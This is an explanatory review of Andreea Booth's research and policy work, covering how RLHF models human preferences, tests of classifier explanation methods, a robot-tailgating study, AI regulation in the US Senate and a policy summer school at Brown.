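In fine-tuning a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is a whole response. Annotators compare single responses, and the algorithm trains the model to produce responses that score highly, regardless of their effect on later turns. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0.

If the scores are rewards, that is hard to justify, because an early response in a conversation can affect all the later ones. The comparisons don't determine the missing discount factor either, because with one-step segments, partial return is just the immediate reward for any γ.

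Knox and colleagues suggest that the scores are better understood as optimal advantages. An advantage already includes the effect of a response on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct and γ no longer matters. For example, a clarifying question may be of little immediate use but lead to a much better answer two turns later, and under this interpretation the annotator has already given the question credit for that later benefit.

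The argument's weakness is that the code is the same under both interpretations. Comparisons of single responses fit either one, so we can't tell from the success of chatbots which is right. The evidence for regret comes from people watching vans on a grid, and a hurried annotator may well not think two turns ahead. The distinction would start to matter if developers used the scores over whole conversations, because adding up advantages as though they were rewards could introduce the bias about when to stop.

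### Learning a policy directly

Regret also takes a lot of computation to calculate. V\* and Q\* depend on the reward function that the algorithm is learning, so in principle the algorithm has to solve the whole task again each time it adjusts that function. In the 2022 study, Knox and colleagues avoided this by estimating the values from a set of policies prepared in advance. That worked for simple reward functions on grids.

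Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the calculation. They use a version of RL that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. In this version, the optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy π\* gives to an action:

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

The constant α sets the size of the bonus. Substituting this into the regret model removes the reward function and leaves only the policy. With α = 1 and no discounting, the predicted chance that a person picks a segment is the probability of its actions under the policy, divided by the sum of the two segments' probabilities. Suppose the policy gives each step towards the goal a probability of 0.8 and each step away 0.1. A segment with two steps towards the goal then has a probability of 0.64, and one with two steps away has 0.01, so the predicted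 chance that a person picks the first is 0.64/0.65, or about 98 per cent. Training adjusts the policy until it predicts people's choices well, with no RL stage.

On simulated robot manipulation from camera images, the method matched earlier RL-based methods while running 1.6 times faster with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it beat them on five of six tasks. The method handles the problem of computation well, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about whether people can recognise good decisions, because it still assumes that they choose by regret. It also produces no separate reward function to check with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient or reuse when the environment changes.

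### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to reduce the mismatch by getting people to answer in the way the preference model assumes, rather than by changing the model. They aim to change how people turn their goals into choices, without changing the goals.

They tried three interventions in the delivery grid. One displayed each segment's partial return or regret while people chose, without telling them to use it. Another taught people to calculate one of these quantities and base their choices on it. The last changed only the question, from the control group's "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended model, compared with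 the control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 partial return, 43 regret, 42 control | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

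Displaying the quantity is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that RLHF is supposed to find. Training people is more realistic, provided it carries over to tasks where nobody knows the reward function. To test this, the researchers trained people on the van task and then had them judge a spaceship task with different rewards. The effect of training carried over for partial return but not for regret.

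Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the result to fatigue. People with regret training reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, and regret is harder to calculate. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people in the new task already fitted the regret model better than people with partial return training fitted the partial return model. People may approximate regret quite well by intuition and do no better when they have to calculate it.

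Most of the interventions also led to better reward functions, but these improvements did not always accompany a change in people's choices. Partial return training on the original task brought people's choices closer to the partial return model but led to worse reward functions than no training. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. Regret training led to better reward functions in the new task even though people's choices had not moved closer to the regret model.

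The effects of wording were hard to predict. In a version of the grid with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted answers that took lucky outcomes into account. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

The samples in these experiments were small and limited to people who understood the task well. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the experiment on wording. They could also check the learned reward functions against the true one, because they had taught it to every participant. A company collecting opinions about chatbot responses has no true reward function to check against, so it couldn't easily tell whether a new question had made the answers more accurate or only more convenient for its algorithm.

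### Preferences as survey answers

Survey researchers have long known that wording affects answers, and that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens in RLHF too, especially with questions about values. Some answers reflect a stable preference. Others are opinions formed on the spot, products of a badly designed question, or responses with no preference behind them. Both the partial return model and the regret model assume a fixed hidden reward function, so neither can recover one from answers that reflect no preference.

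Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent annotators in two public datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, but the choice of annotators can clearly affect the result. Consistency checks also miss annotators who interpret the same question differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both are consistent, but averaging their answers mixes two different questions.

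Booth, Samantha D'Alonzo and the survey researcher Frauke Kreuter argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a model may output. They focus on how companies select and instruct raters. Companies tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements, so the training data reflects the companies' rules as well as the raters' views.

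D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of the standards of survey research in defining which population the raters represent, in showing that the questions measure what they are meant to, and in combining and interpreting the answers. They also read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, and conclude that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge whose values a deployed model reflects.

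## Checking what a system learned and governing its use

People can specify a task carefully and still get a system that learned something else, so someone has to inspect what it learned. Booth worked on four studies of this problem between 2017 and 2022. The studies used image classifiers, small text models and simple robots, all far less capable than current systems, so their results are early evidence about how inspection can fail.

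### Looking beyond the test set

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. Developers usually check one on a test set, a collection of examples it didn't see in training. If a kind of failure is rare, the test set may contain no examples of it. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to generate the missing examples.

The user picks a response, such as full confidence that an image contains a cube, and the method searches for realistic inputs that produce it. Suppose p(x) is the probability that an input x occurs, f(x) is the classifier's confidence in the chosen category and t is the target confidence. The method samples inputs with probability proportional to

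p(x) · exp(−(f(x) − t)² / 2σ²)

The factor p(x) keeps the inputs realistic, and the exponential favours inputs whose confidence is close to the target. Hardly any inputs match the target exactly, so the search would have no guidance without the tolerance σ, which gives some weight to near misses. Booth and colleagues set σ to 0.05. With a target of 1, an input with a confidence of 0.95 keeps 61 per cent of its weight, and one with a confidence of 0.8 keeps about 0.03 per cent.

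Nobody can write down p(x) for data like handwritten digits, so the researchers trained a generative model that turns a short list of random numbers into an image. They then searched over those numbers.

To find confident mistakes, the researchers left one category out of the images and searched for images that the classifier still confidently assigned to that category, since any such classification had to be wrong. One computer-drawn scene contained only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier was 97.1 per cent confident that it contained one sphere. When they removed a small red cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1 per cent.

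Test sets were much less informative than Bayes-TrEx. The classifier appeared to misclassify 84 of 10,000 handwritten test digits with high confidence, but when the researchers relabelled those 84 by hand, they found that 60 had the wrong label. The test set contained images ambiguous to the classifier for only 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, such as 1 and 7, while Bayes-TrEx produced examples for 38.

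That last comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The ambiguous digits came from a generative model that makes blurry images. With a sharper model, the search rarely succeeded, and a further test indicated that the classifier was seldom unsure about sharp, realistic digits. Some of the 38 pairs may therefore be more informative about blur than about the digits the classifier would be given in use.

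Bayes-TrEx also raised doubts about a classifier that looked better on the usual measure. A technique for adapting a classifier from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits increased its accuracy from 61 to 71 per cent. On generated digits classified with high confidence, however, the adapted version was right 72 per cent of the time and the original 80 per cent. The researchers labelled only 100 images for each version, so this gap could be due to chance.

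The search's main limit is that it works only when a fairly short list of numbers can describe the inputs, which rules out much of what people now use AI for. Booth and colleagues also warn that finding no bad examples doesn't prove there are none, and could lead developers to trust a system too much.

### Testing explanations against a known answer

Once developers have a puzzling example, they often use a feature attribution method, which scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the classifier's answer. For images, the result is a heat map called a saliency map. Booth and colleagues made one for the scene with the imaginary sphere, and it highlighted the small red cylinder. Removing the cylinder confirmed that the map was right, but developers often don't know what to remove.

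Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to find cancer in X-rays, and many of the images come from a specialist cancer centre that stamps the time in one corner. The classifier could learn to look for the stamp. A saliency map should reveal this, but if it highlights the lungs instead, the hospital can't tell whether the classifier is sound or the map is wrong.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, altered datasets so that they knew which features a classifier had to be using. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels by coin flip, which made the birds useless for predicting the label. Then they added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to every image with one of the labels. A classifier that ignored the artefact would be right about half the time, so one that scored above 95 per cent had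 to be using it. A correct explanation of that classifier should therefore put nearly all the importance on the altered region.

They trained 100 classifiers this way, and 70 passed the 95 per cent mark. None of the five saliency methods they tested on those 70 consistently identified the artefact. The best, SHAP, put 69 per cent of the importance on the altered region on average. That region covered 40 per cent of the image, so a random map would have scored about 40. The methods often did worse when the classifier relied on the absence of a watermark. SHAP was also worse at detecting faint watermarks, which people most need help finding, than obvious ones.

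The researchers also tested attention, a part of some neural networks that gives each word a weight. People sometimes read these weights as an explanation. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model classified over 97 per cent of reviews correctly, which it could do only by using these words. Yet the words, which made up 7.9 per cent of the text, received only 8.6 per cent of the attention.

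These are strong results about the methods tested, because the researchers knew what each model had to be using. It is less clear how far they generalise, because the artefacts were artificial and the attention model was a recurrent network that read short reviews, which is very different from a modern language model. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before trusting an explanation method, developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that the method finds it. This advice doesn't depend on how far the results generalise.

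Booth told MIT News, in *How to help humans understand robots*, that researchers release methods to users without such a check. After they design an explanation, she said, "it looks good to us, and we ship it".

### Showing people how a robot behaves

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if the person looking at it learns the right lesson. *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, a 2022 paper by Booth, Sharma and colleagues, reviewed 35 studies in which people taught robots or learned what the robots would do, and compared them with two theories from psychology and education.

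According to Analogical Transfer Theory, people understand something new by matching it to something familiar. Pedestrians expect a delivery robot that looks like a car to move like one, so they may misjudge it if its wheels let it move sideways. The theory also implies that designers should align examples so that their differences stand out. In two of the RLHF systems in the review, people had to compare clips that began and ended in different situations, which made the comparison unnecessarily hard.

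Variation Theory is about the order in which people should see examples. The table applies the theory's four steps to a person learning about an agent that walks to the goal in the small grid described earlier.

| Step | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | The agent walks to the goal several times from the same square |
| Contrast | The policy | In the same grid, another agent paces beside the goal |
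| Generalisation | The surroundings | The original agent walks to goals in other corners |
| Fusion | Everything | Both agents act in many different grids |

None of the 35 studies followed this sequence. Many went straight to fusion, where a viewer can't easily tell whether a robot acted differently because its policy or its surroundings had changed. Booth told MIT News that studies also rarely show people the negative examples they need "to understand what the robot is not".

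One of the reviewed studies offers some support, because its robots learned better from people's physical corrections when the robots updated one feature of their behaviour at a time. But Booth and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and much of the evidence for the two theories comes from teaching subjects such as mathematics. A designer also still has to work out which aspects of a robot's behaviour matter, since the theories don't specify them. Booth planned to rebuild some of the earlier experiments to see whether the recommended order helps.

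### A robot at a locked door

Booth's earliest study of human judgement was her undergraduate thesis at Harvard, which tested whether people would let an unknown robot into a secure building. For *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), the researchers put a small wheeled robot outside two student dormitories. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which asked passers-by, "Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors told residents not to admit strangers, and students had received an email about thieves less than a week earlier.

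In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, a food delivery company the researchers invented. In others it started inside and asked to leave. The table shows how often people helped.

| Robot's request | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| To leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, delivering food | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

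The cookies made a large difference to people on their own, and groups helped the plain robot far more often than individuals did. Both effects were statistically significant. When one member of a group asked the robot whether it had a swipe card, it just repeated its request, and the group let it in.

People mentioned the possibility of a bomb in 15 of the 72 trials, and in 13 of those they helped the robot anyway. This result is alarming but weak evidence, because the rate of helping wasn't statistically different from that in the other trials. Many of the remarks may also have come from interviews afterwards. Interviewers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, which was more likely to bring up a bomb than asking people who had refused why they did so.

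Booth told Harvard SEAS that she worried "we trust robots too much". The study shows that people will let in a robot they know nothing about, but it doesn't show that they trust robots more than other strangers, because it had no comparison with a person asking to come in. Booth and colleagues cite a US government test in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The participants in the robot study were mostly students who had probably never met such a robot, and several were filming it. Once robots are common, people might become more careful around them or stop noticing them.

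### AI law and the Senate

If individuals can't reliably judge a system, much depends on the rules its developers and users must follow. During her Senate fellowship, Booth worked on such rules for the Democratic staff of the banking committee, which oversees much of the law on banks, mortgages and consumer finance. In her published account of the job, she doesn't claim credit for any particular bill or hearing.

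In the summary of *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, a talk at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Booth argues that the United States does regulate AI in meaningful ways, contrary to common belief. Most American laws don't mention a particular technology, so a bank that uses AI must obey the same lending law as a bank that uses paper forms.

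Several federal agencies enforce laws of this kind. Booth's examples include the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets. She also names the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology.

One drawback of relying on old laws is that somebody has to decide how they apply to new technology. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, but the Supreme Court ended that in 2024. Booth says the change alters the courts' role in regulating AI. It presumably also makes it riskier for an agency to read a 1970s law as covering a neural network.

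Her main example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress passed to improve women's access to credit. The law requires lenders to explain why they refused a loan or offered worse terms. Booth concludes that it "effectively precludes" lenders from using deep learning to support these decisions, because they couldn't explain the results.

This goes further than the requirement she describes, which is to provide an explanation and doesn't ban any type of model. A lender could use a neural network and then produce reasons with a method such as SHAP. But Booth's research with Zhou gives reason to doubt those explanations. If an attribution method can miss a watermark that a classifier depends on, it could also identify income as the problem when the model had relied on something else. The error rates for loan applications won't be the same as for photographs, but a lender would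 need to test the method before relying on that difference.

Booth also discusses the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which protect consumers' financial data. She wants updates to disparate impact law, which covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more than another. Consumers should be able to understand and contest decisions that involve AI.

Some gaps in oversight need an act of Congress. Banks and lenders often rent computing power or AI models from technology companies. By Booth's count, five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine and regulate these suppliers. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees a large part of the mortgage market, is one of the two that can't. If a mortgage company relied on a supplier's faulty model, the agency couldn't inspect that supplier directly. Booth calls on Congress to give it this power.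 She also suggests creating a data protection agency, or a data protection bureau within the Federal Trade Commission.

The Senate Banking Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Housing* (2026), the printed record of a January 2024 subcommittee hearing, contains arguments for such changes and objections to them. Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance cited research finding that pricing algorithms overcharged Black and Latino consumers by $765 million a year. She asked Congress to help agencies apply existing laws and to pass new ones. Senator Cynthia Lummis, the subcommittee's senior Republican, agreed that AI could reinforce discrimination but warned against overly broad rules. She objected that a proposed securities rule on predictive data analysis would have covered even basic spreadsheets.

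Booth says researchers who study AI governance need to know how government already works, including how it buys technology and who is liable when a product causes harm. That seems right for her own subject. For example, a researcher who wants to improve explanations for loan applicants needs to know what the law requires a lender to explain.

### Teaching computer scientists about policy

Booth set up the AI Policy Summer School at Brown to teach policy to other technical researchers. The university's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR) runs the school. In CNTR's *Brown leads the charge in tech & AI policy education*, she says that many programmes teach policymakers about AI but few teach AI researchers about policy.

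About 270 people applied for the first session, in July 2025. Brown CS's *CNTR's AI Policy Summer School Teaches The Nation's Top Students* reports that the school accepted eleven graduate students, three undergraduates and two postdoctoral researchers. They spent three days at Brown, then travelled to Washington to meet congressional staff, with one-page documents on the policies they supported. Speakers included Helen Toner of Georgetown University and Kiri Wagstaff, a former NASA researcher who gave the talk *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

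The White House published its AI Action Plan within a day of the school's opening, so the students had something specific to discuss. The plan called for more AI infrastructure, and the students talked to congressional offices about bipartisan ways to reduce red tape for sustainable data centres. Booth didn't expect the meetings to change policy immediately. The published evidence of the school's effect so far is enthusiastic student feedback, which can't show whether the students went on to influence policy or do better research.

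Where the students come from matters as well as what they know, because members of Congress usually agree to meet their own constituents. When CNTR invited applications for 2025, it gave priority to people from less represented states, for example favoring New Mexico over Massachusetts.

Twenty graduate students attended the 2026 session, which Brown's Watson School co-sponsored. Most had about four meetings in Washington. In the Watson School's *AI Policy Summer School seeks to build pipeline of AI experts*, Booth said a public backlash against AI had revived interest in regulation and bipartisan efforts were starting to appear. She added that the Trump administration had retreated from its early push for deregulation, with an executive order proposing voluntary government testing of new models before release. Booth described herself as neither fully optimistic nor fully cynical about AI,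 and said much would depend on whether early attempts to regulate it went well.
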